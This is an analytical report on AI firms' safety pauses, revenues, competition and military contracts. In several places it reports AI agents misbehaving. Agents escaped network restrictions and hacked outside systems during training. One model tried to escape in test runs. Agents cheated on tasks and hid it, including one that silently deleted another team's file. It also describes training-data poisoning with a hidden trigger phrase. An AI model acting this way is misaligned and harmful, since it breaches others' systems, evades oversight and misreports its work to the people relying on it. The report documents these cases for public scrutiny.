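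The pauses cost money and took time, which is evidence against the view that the companies care only about speed. But they were short, and each company set its own terms. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes two companies competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

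OpenAI's next release shows how much discretion its framework gives the company. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its coming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking capabilities, its highest level of concern. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI had said it expected to revise its rules before any model reached that level, but in August it was still planning the revision, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. The warning therefore delayed the release by a month at most. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, so the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rules.

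On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training. The alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until engineers stopped it. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and held back a later model. That week, it also emerged that the company had taken 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that OpenAI's agents had breached the agency's systems.

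Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one such test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, but the task was impossible without escaping, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. Altman said OpenAI had disclosed incidents more slowly than it would have liked because it first had to understand enormous activity logs.

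### The case for gradual release

OpenAI has long argued that laboratory tests cannot predict everything people will do with a model, so a developer should release successive models while they are still fairly weak, learn from their use, and give society time to adapt. The alternative, on this view, is to build in private for years and then release a far more powerful system to people who have never used one. OpenAI's framework supports part of the argument, because it treats the result of any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

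Bing and GPT-4o partly support the argument, because millions of users found faults that the companies' tests had not measured, and the companies changed the products within days. But people had noticed signs of both faults earlier. A user in India had complained about Bing, and OpenAI's own testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update. If the companies had taken these warnings more seriously, they could have learned much of what they did from a small trial.

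Public use is also a poor way to detect harm that develops slowly or in private. Users can spread a flattering answer across social media in an afternoon, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot may go unnoticed until a parent reads the transcripts.

The argument is also for releasing AI in small steps, but companies have often taken large ones. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months and checked for misuse between releases, but it opened ChatGPT to anyone with an account on the first day. A release can also leave less time to learn if rivals rush out their own models in response, as Google did in 2023.

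Gradual release protects least against the danger that appeared in the summer of 2026, when models broke into outside systems during tests. Those models were running without the safeguards of the public versions, and Anthropic says the safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

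## Market and usage figures for AI in phones and everyday software

In the release models, a company weighs the revenue from an early launch against its own losses if the product fails. The main AI companies' accounts show roughly how large that revenue is and how much they have spent hoping to earn it.

### Users, revenue and spending

ChatGPT had almost a billion weekly users in July 2026, seven months after OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It has since passed 1.2 billion. Most users pay nothing. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) reported about 50 million paying users out of 900 million. By December 2026, more than 100 million users were paying, or roughly one in twelve.

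Every answer uses computing power, so free users cost OpenAI money. The cost of running its models quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT to help cover its costs, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. A company that funds its chatbot with advertising earns more the longer people use it.

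OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, when its operating loss was $20.92 billion. For 2026 it expected revenue of $35 billion and a net cash outflow of $45 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), which relays reports by The Information and the Financial Times. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, so revenue covered a little over 40% of its costs.

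Anthropic lost only $567 million in the same quarter, despite heavy spending. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in those three months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay for AI with profits from their older businesses, but they have little cash left over. In the first nine months of 2026, they invested $496.7 billion in data centres and other fixed assets and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, the difference was $144 billion. The table also shows the companies' investment plans for the full year, from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and their free cash flow (the cash that remains after investment), from Financial Times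 figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

| Company | Invested, January to September 2026 | Planned for all of 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $175.7 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Google | $132 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $106 billion | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $83.1 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

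These sums are much larger than the four companies' spending on consumer assistants. Much of the equipment serves businesses that rent computing power, and that market is growing fast. Amazon's quarterly cloud revenue rose 39% in a year, to $46 billion.

Finance.ua reports that Google's managers conceded that its AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Google is replacing part of its most profitable product with something that earns less. This makes sense if it expects users would otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT, so it is fairly good evidence of rivalry. Google may also expect the advertising to improve.

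### Why earlier spending adds to the pressure

A finished data centre changes whether a new product is worth launching, because in economic theory a company should ignore money it can't get back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product would bring in $10 per user and that each user costs $4 in electricity and staff and $8 in chips. Before the company buys the chips, it would expect to lose $2 per user. Once it owns them, it would gain $6 per user, and every month of delay leaves the chips idle while they lose value.

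OpenAI has also committed to spending $750 billion on computing through 2030, more than twenty times its expected revenue for 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). In February, the company did not expect to take in more cash than it spent until 2030, so it needs investors and lenders until then. In early December it was still trying to raise $20 billion, and borrowing was expensive because the major agencies had not given it a credit rating, according to Dina.

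Investors have seen a forecast in which OpenAI's revenue triples to about $105 billion in 2027. Delaying that whole rise by a month would lower 2027 revenue by about $9 billion. Holding back a single model would cost less, because customers would keep paying for the existing ones.

The larger companies have borrowed too. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Shareholders have begun to object to the cost, and the four companies in the table lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results. That could slow the building of data centres, but it is less likely to slow releases, because the companies need sales to justify the data centres they already have.

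The companies borrowed and built because they already intended to sell AI, so investment does not explain why they began to deploy it. The spending makes that decision harder to reverse, especially for OpenAI, which has no older business to fall back on.

### How long a technical lead lasts

A company that waits also risks losing its technical lead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A closed model that outperforms Kimi is therefore even closer to the leader. On its own index of capabilities, Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap was much wider at the end of 2024, when it reached 9.8 months by the measure in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

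These figures probably make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, on purpose or by accident, which raises its score without making it equally good at new tasks.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, or by almost half every three months. Earlier estimates cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

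A short lead reduces the reward for being first, because customers can soon get the same capability elsewhere for less. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that a company can hardly hold a market advantage unless it keeps improving its models or offers something else, such as better integration with other software.

But a short lead also makes waiting more expensive. A developer that spends three more months on tests may find that a free model now does about as well, and that customers expect to pay about half as much. Its own costs will have fallen too, so its profit may not halve. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on AI models, points out that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and that people pay for this even as open models improve. If so, a developer earns most in the short period when only its model can do a task,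 and a delay uses up part of that period.

The second effect seems stronger for companies at the frontier, because their income depends on repeated short leads. Users respond to new models. Muppidi's *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* reports that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late November 2025, after Google released a new model. However, downloads show only that people tried Gemini, and many probably kept ChatGPT.

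### Assistants that people did not ask for

A company that owns a popular phone operating system, search engine or office program can put its AI assistant in front of many users even if its model isn't the best. Microsoft, Meta and Google have all done this, though their prices differ, as do the ways users can decline the assistant.

In January 2025, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the consumer versions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. It raised the US price of the Personal plan from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. Subscribers could switch Copilot off inside the programs, but to keep the old price they had to move to a "Classic" plan without Copilot.

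The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers by presenting their only options as paying more or cancelling, and that it had revealed the Classic plan only to people who started to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November and offered refunds to Australians who switched. The case concerned what Microsoft told customers, so it did not test whether a company may bundle an assistant with office software.

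Businesses had to buy Copilot as an extra. In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million Copilot subscriptions of this kind, compared with more than 450 million paid business subscriptions to Microsoft 365. Most customers who had the choice did not buy it, though it was also expensive. Demand may have grown since. LaC News24 credits Copilot with helping to raise Microsoft 365's business cloud revenue by 17% in the third quarter of 2026.

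Meta built its free assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp. When the assistant reached Europe in March 2025, users could ignore its button but not remove it. In July, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether Meta was abusing its dominant position. In October, Meta announced terms that would bar other companies' general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp starting in January 2026. In December, the Italian authority ordered Meta to suspend those terms, and in February 2026 the European Commission told Meta that it intended to impose its own interim measures.

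Google began placing AI answers above its search results in the United States in May 2024. It offered no setting to turn them off, although users could choose a filter that showed only web links. A Google executive testified in the US government's case over the company's search monopoly that Google began paying Samsung in January 2025 to preinstall Gemini on its phones. In September 2025, the judge barred Google from making exclusive contracts for Gemini but let it keep paying to have the app preinstalled.

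Usage is a poor measure of demand when AI is installed by default. Meta announced in May 2025 that Meta AI had a billion monthly users, but many of them encountered it in an app they had installed to message friends. ChatGPT's figures are better evidence of demand, since most of its users had to seek it out.

Competition authorities could make the AI race safer or more dangerous by keeping WhatsApp and Samsung phones open to other chatbots. If users can switch easily, a company gains less by being first, and Choi and colleagues recommend reducing that gain. But openness also helps more rivals survive, and in most of the race models, safety falls as the number of rivals rises.

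### Safety differences between competitors

Companies in the same market get different results in safety tests, which suggests that competition does not force every developer to cut safety to the same level. In December 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test covers 25 scenarios in 11 settings and that Gray Swan runs each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

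Such lapses are minor, but Gray Swan sees them as a sign of larger problems where the stakes are higher, according to *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). The Center for AI Safety runs a similar test, CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives its October results. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers company policy as well as models. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

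| Company | Safety index, July 2026 | Cheating in Gray Swan's test | Cheating in CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 4.1% (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 11% (Opus 5.5) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | no figure reported |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | no figure reported | 39% (Muse Spark 1.3) |
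| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | no figure reported | 75% |

The index also gave Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and Mistral 0.33.

Google's results are the most informative because its models differ from one another almost as much as the companies do. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of Neon, cheated in 18.6% of runs. Evidently the same company, under the same commercial pressure, can produce models that cheat rarely or often. Either its developers gave the problem more attention in some models than in others, or they don't yet know how to control it reliably.

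The rankings are less stable than the table suggests. Muse Spark came second in CheatBench, so any OpenAI model in that test must have cheated in at least 39% of cases, though GPT-6.2 Astra had not yet come out. Gray Swan tests models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Two Gemini models did best on this test and an open-weight Nvidia model did worst, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it funds its own public tests and controls the findings, but it develops other safety tests with Nvidia, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

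No developer has eliminated cheating by its AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Customers also want a low cheating rate. A company that buys an agent to write software loses money if the agent fakes the result, so competition may have led OpenAI and Anthropic to reduce cheating. Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". This can work for faults that buyers notice, but it doesn't similarly reward precautions that mainly protect outsiders, such as those against an engineered pandemic.

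The safety index covers more of these costly precautions, and the companies differ less on them. None got better than a D+ for existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very advanced systems. The Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four had cited competitors. Competition may therefore explain why the leading companies have weakened their commitments, while their own choices explain much of the difference between them.

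The index has its own weaknesses. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the summer's break-ins. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, so some of their low marks may reflect missing answers rather than bad practice. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit a company that publishes its models for anyone to download.

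OpenAI lost more than twenty times as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, yet it came second in the index and its newest model cheated least. That counts against a simple link between a company's losses and its carelessness, but nine companies are too few to separate the effect of money from those of size, country, leadership and the choice to publish a model's weights. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a developer with plenty of customers can afford a large safety team, and a reputation for safety may attract customers.

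All nine companies also face competitors, so comparing them can't show how careful any of them would be without competition. Tracking one company's testing as its lead over its rivals grew and shrank would give better evidence.

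## How one AI model comes to serve both civilians and armed forces

Most general-purpose models the Pentagon uses are adapted versions of commercial ones. A developer trains a model for paying customers and the public. The developer or a cloud company then installs it on secure government computers, and engineers connect it to military data. The developer may also change which requests the model refuses, and it agrees with the military on how the model may be used. Training costs far more than adaptation, and the military pays for very little of the training.

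### What the commercial market has already paid for

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Spread over two years, each contract would be worth at most $100 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $200 million on computing about every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

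Sums of this size could not have financed the models and are too small to explain why the companies built them. The companies may be hoping for much larger orders later. Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that the companies have been competing for money that Congress set aside in 2025 for military AI and offensive cyber operations.

### Secure computers

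Copying a finished model onto another computer is easy, but getting permission to run it there can be slow. The Pentagon sorts its cloud networks by "impact level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and level 6 is for information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is for more highly classified material.

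According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, the Pentagon's AI chief said that choosing a supplier now takes less than ten days instead of months. Security approval can still take up to 18 months, though his office is trying to shorten this.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle already ran secure data centres for the government before the 2025 contracts, so the Pentagon could add AI models without building new data centres, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models had approval for the highest classification level by mid-2025, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

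Several OpenAI employees told reporters that the Pentagon used OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI's own rules still banned military use. According to TechRadar, Microsoft had a licence to sell the models and did not apply the same rules. A developer that licenses its model to another company can therefore lose control over who uses it, even if nobody downloads a copy.

Computing power is the expensive part. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre, and that secure computers are very costly. The department has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme in which contractors would run government-owned data centres, according to DefenseScoop's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

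### Maven and GenAI.mil

A commercial language model has no information about where an enemy's tanks are today, so the military has to connect it to live data. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops and the US government owns, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Users can identify targets, compare ways to respond and follow the results in the same program. By July 2025, the Pentagon had built language models into Maven and two of its other data platforms.

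Claude was the main language model in Maven until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms in early 2026. OpenAI has since replaced Anthropic there, according to Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026). The Pentagon can replace one general-purpose model with another within months and keep the rest of the system, which weakens any single supplier's position.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran, in which US forces used the system. Until October, the Marine Corps's licence covered only selected units, and only on the secret network. It now covers every command, including the reserves, and Marines also use Maven for routine situation reports.

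Il Foglio puts the Pentagon's 2027 allocation for Maven at $2.3 billion, almost three times the combined ceiling of the four model contracts. The military therefore pays much more for data links, secure computers and its own software than for the models.

Project Maven began in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, to help analysts find objects in drone video. The Pentagon already wanted AI for targeting, and would probably have something like Maven today even if chatbots had never been invented. Israel's targeting systems, Gospel and Lavender, are not general-purpose models either. Dual-use technology explains how language models spread through the armed forces so quickly and cheaply, but not why governments want AI to help choose targets.

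GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial chatbots, is a purer example of dual use. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok, approved for level 5, followed on 31 August 2026. The Pentagon had also planned to include Claude, but the dispute with Anthropic prevented it.

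| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 | AI users in the department |
| April 2026 | more than 1.2 million | People who had used GenAI.mil |
| May 2026 | more than 1.3 million | People who had used GenAI.mil |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million | GenAI.mil users |
| September 2026 | more than 2 million | Users in a single week |

The April count comes from DefenseScoop (2026), and the September count comes from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, gave the December and June figures and described the 1.5 million as people using AI "every day". He was probably speaking loosely, since only six weeks earlier the department had counted 1.3 million people who had ever used the platform. The growth is still impressive, and Michael's explanation was that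 people will use such tools if someone puts them in front of them. People also used Meta AI once it was put in front of them in WhatsApp.

Heavy use doesn't prove that the tools work well. The Pentagon says that GenAI.mil has cut many tasks from months to days, but Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the department had offered only the amount of use as evidence of success. She asked how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models (Warren, 2026).

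### Why nuclear technology is easier to separate

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up 3 to 5% of the atoms. A bomb usually needs about 90%. Inspectors can measure the difference with instruments, and they can weigh the material to check whether any is missing.

No similar measurement separates a civilian language model from a military one. A model that summarises insurance claims and one that summarises intercepted messages may have identical parameters. They differ in the documents and instructions they receive and in who reads their answers, and an inspector who examined only the model would see none of these differences. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) extends the argument to the components used to build AI, claiming that governments could not restrict the hardware or software without also restricting ordinary computing,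 because neither is distinctive to AI. It describes training data as the only ingredient specific to AI and proposes placing controls there.

Civilian nuclear technology can also be put to military use, but less easily than AI. Enriching uranium for power stations takes more than half of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb, and India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But an army can turn a commercial AI model to a new purpose by typing a different request, while a government that diverts nuclear material needs large plants and months of work, and may leave traces that inspectors can find.

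### How the companies changed their rules

A developer's usage policy sets the rules for what customers may do with its models. OpenAI, Meta and Google each loosened theirs in the 18 months before the July 2025 contracts.

OpenAI acted first, in January 2024, when it removed its ban on using its models for "military and warfare" but kept its bans on developing weapons and injuring people. OpenAI said it wanted general principles that were easy to remember and apply, and that the old wording seemed to forbid work it approved of, such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Its explanation did not mention China or any competitor.

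By February 2026, OpenAI's reasons had changed. The company argues in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" because potential adversaries are increasingly using AI.

Meta's licence for Llama, a family of open-weight models, prohibited military use, espionage and work for nuclear industries. On 4 November 2024, Meta made an exception for US agencies that deal with national security and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that the United States and other democracies would benefit if American open models did better than Chinese ones.

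Google adopted its AI rules in 2018 after thousands of employees protested its work on Project Maven. It gave up the project and promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. On 4 February 2025, it removed that promise, along with one about surveillance. Hassabis, who had signed the statement on the risk of extinction less than two years earlier, explained the change with another executive, James Manyika. They said there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

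Meta and Google both cited rivalry between states as a reason for changing their rules. They also stood to gain customers, and a company that wants military contracts has an incentive to talk about China. The order of events doesn't show which motive mattered more, because either one would lead a company to change its rules before signing a contract. But when OpenAI first explained its decision to allow military work, in early 2024, it didn't cite a foreign rival.

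### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that seven companies would supply AI for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026), so later accounts count eight. The agreements cover networks at levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists warfighting, intelligence and administration as purposes.

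Until shortly before the Pentagon's deals with other suppliers, Claude was the only AI model available on the classified network, according to Valinsky. Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models had approval for classified work in 2025, but it may not have been in use. The Pentagon said that having more suppliers would keep it from depending on one company. Warren noted reports that officials also hoped the deals would push Anthropic to drop its conditions.

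Of the eight companies, Nvidia mainly makes chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle contribute their data centres. Reflection, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, had not yet released a model. Warren asked why the Pentagon had chosen it, and whether all eight companies had accepted the same terms. The Pentagon published neither the contracts nor the sums involved, and Noury reports that it did not immediately answer a question about the money.

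### What "any lawful use" leaves open

The Pentagon announced that it may put the companies' technology to "lawful operational use". Under such "any lawful use" terms, the developer adds no limits on military use beyond those in law. OpenAI agreed to a version of these terms on 27 February 2026 and published extracts, so its contract is the easiest to examine.

OpenAI says it will not let the Pentagon use its models to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower and, read alone, forbids little that the Pentagon's own policy did not already forbid. It rules out independent control of such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren observes that no US law bans lethal autonomous weapons. The department's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean that a person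 approves each attack.

Besides that clause, OpenAI relies on several other safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud rather than installing them on weapons, keeps control of its safety software, and has engineers with security clearance who help the military. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It also maintains that a later, looser policy would not apply, because the contract refers to the laws and policies of February 2026.

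Running the model in the cloud is the most useful of these protections, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a distant data centre. But a drone that still has its link could receive a target the model had chosen. Safety then depends largely on whether OpenAI's engineers can see how officers use the model's answers, and a developer may see very little. Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in one US airstrike on Iran, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

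Critics made a similar objection to OpenAI's promise not to assist mass surveillance of Americans. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a source who told The Verge that every term depended on whether a use was technically legal. The first version of the contract mentioned only "private information", which did not clearly cover location records and other personal data that anyone can buy from brokers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that after the criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added an explicit ban on using such data for deliberate surveillance of Americans. The change took three days, so the Pentagon had not treated the original wording as a fixed condition.

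### What the contract documents contain

The Intercept sued under the US freedom of information law and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, about the 2025 contracts and later amendments. It published its findings on 8 September 2026 and disclosed that it is also suing OpenAI over copyright.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all agreed to build prototypes for purposes that included "warfighting", military intelligence, logistics and automated decisions. The companies would give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how well those models worked and what future models might do, and comment on its AI strategy. In return, they could receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would improve the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

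The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should make the forecasts. Khlaaf is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Her objection is reasonable, but the Pentagon would still need information from the developers, who know things about their unreleased models that no outsider does.

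OpenAI's amendment of 27 February adds that its engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run US operations in each region. The amendment also has a section on oversight of the system, but the government blacked out the entire section. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, though they do not include those companies' agreements for classified networks.

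The companies developed the underlying models for the commercial market, but under these terms they agreed to adapt them for war and to advise their military customer. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the dual-use explanation, in which an army adopts a civilian product and nobody sets out to build a military one. Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, concluded that the laboratories were much more closely integrated with the Pentagon than outsiders had known.

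### Refusals and the disputed clause

Developers train public chatbots to refuse some requests. ChatGPT, for example, will not help the public plan an attack or choose targets for a strike. But an intelligence analyst who asks about an enemy's explosives may have a good reason, so a military version has to refuse less often or distinguish between users.

Anthropic dealt with this by making Claude Gov, a separate version for classified networks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws partly on private sources, reports that Claude Gov was better at handling classified material but still refused some requests, and that separate software monitored its use. OpenAI says that other developers, which it does not name, have reduced or removed their models' safeguards for national security customers and relied on usage policies instead.

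Documents released to The Intercept set off a dispute about what the Pentagon had asked of OpenAI. An updated contract labelled P00003 calls for models with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that none of the released files is marked as a draft.

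A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. By his account, the text was an earlier Pentagon draft, and the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it and before the two sides signed. A Pentagon official suggested that someone had confused the released records with the signed contract. The department later said that the phrase appears in no active contract, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*.

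Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI has not published the full contract and the government redacted much of the updated agreement. The signature of 6 February and the lawyer's first answer support The Intercept's reading. But two explicit denials contradict it, and officials who process hundreds of pages could easily release the wrong version. By both accounts, the Pentagon wanted the clause. If OpenAI's account is right, the company refused the Pentagon on a point of safety and still got the contract.

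It is also unclear what the clause would have meant. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards, but it could also mean one that refuses only where the contract requires it to.

### Open-weight models

OpenAI runs its own models, so it can refuse requests, watch for misuse and cut off customers. A developer that releases its model's weights gives up these powers.

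Open models appeal to the Pentagon because it can inspect them, alter them for its own tasks and run them on isolated networks. Its agreement with Nvidia centres on the Nemotron family of open models, and Reflection plans to release open models too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security. No supplier can take an open model away, which is an obvious further attraction after the dispute with Anthropic.

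Other armed forces have the same freedom. On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some at institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, with 13 billion parameters, to answer military questions, and called it ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI.

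The paper is weak evidence that any military used ChatBIT. The researchers trained it on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, Reuters could not confirm how well it worked, and no one showed that a Chinese unit had adopted it. Withholding American models would achieve less today, because the best open-weight model in December 2026 was Chinese.

But the case does show that a ban in an open licence restricts only those willing to obey it, since Meta could not take Llama back after releasing it. US agencies and their contractors were among those willing to obey, and Meta lifted its ban on military use for them three days after the Reuters report. Meta may have planned this earlier, but the report made the ban hard to defend. One army's access to an open model can become a reason to give another army access.

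### The case for buying commercial models and the case against

The Pentagon calls its approach "commercial-first". In 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) defended the approach with arguments that are strong for office work. It said that AI companies had the best technology and the people who understood it, and that existing products would get AI to the forces faster. The companies would also learn what the military needs by working with it. Having several competing suppliers lets the Pentagon change models as better ones appear.

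They are less convincing for intelligence and targeting, the subject of *Mind the Gap* by Khlaaf and colleagues. The paper argues that the debate about dual-use AI has focused on whether chatbots could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and has neglected existing military uses.

Khlaaf and colleagues also warn about the personal data used to train commercial models. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and images from the internet, which include information about ordinary people. The same details that help a company choose advertisements can help an army decide whom to watch or attack. Since anyone can buy access to the models, an adversary could use them against the citizens whose data went into them. The researchers find no method that reliably prevents this and want developers to remove personal information from the training data. That would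 help, but the Pentagon could still get such information from the large commercial datasets it buys directly.

Security is another concern. An attacker can hide harmful material on websites that developers are likely to use for training, or bribe one of the many contract workers who rate a model's answers. The model might then behave normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. Armed forces normally require suppliers to document where each part of a system comes from, but no one can do this for billions of web pages. Attacks that work on one commercial model also often work on others, so an enemy could practise on the public version.

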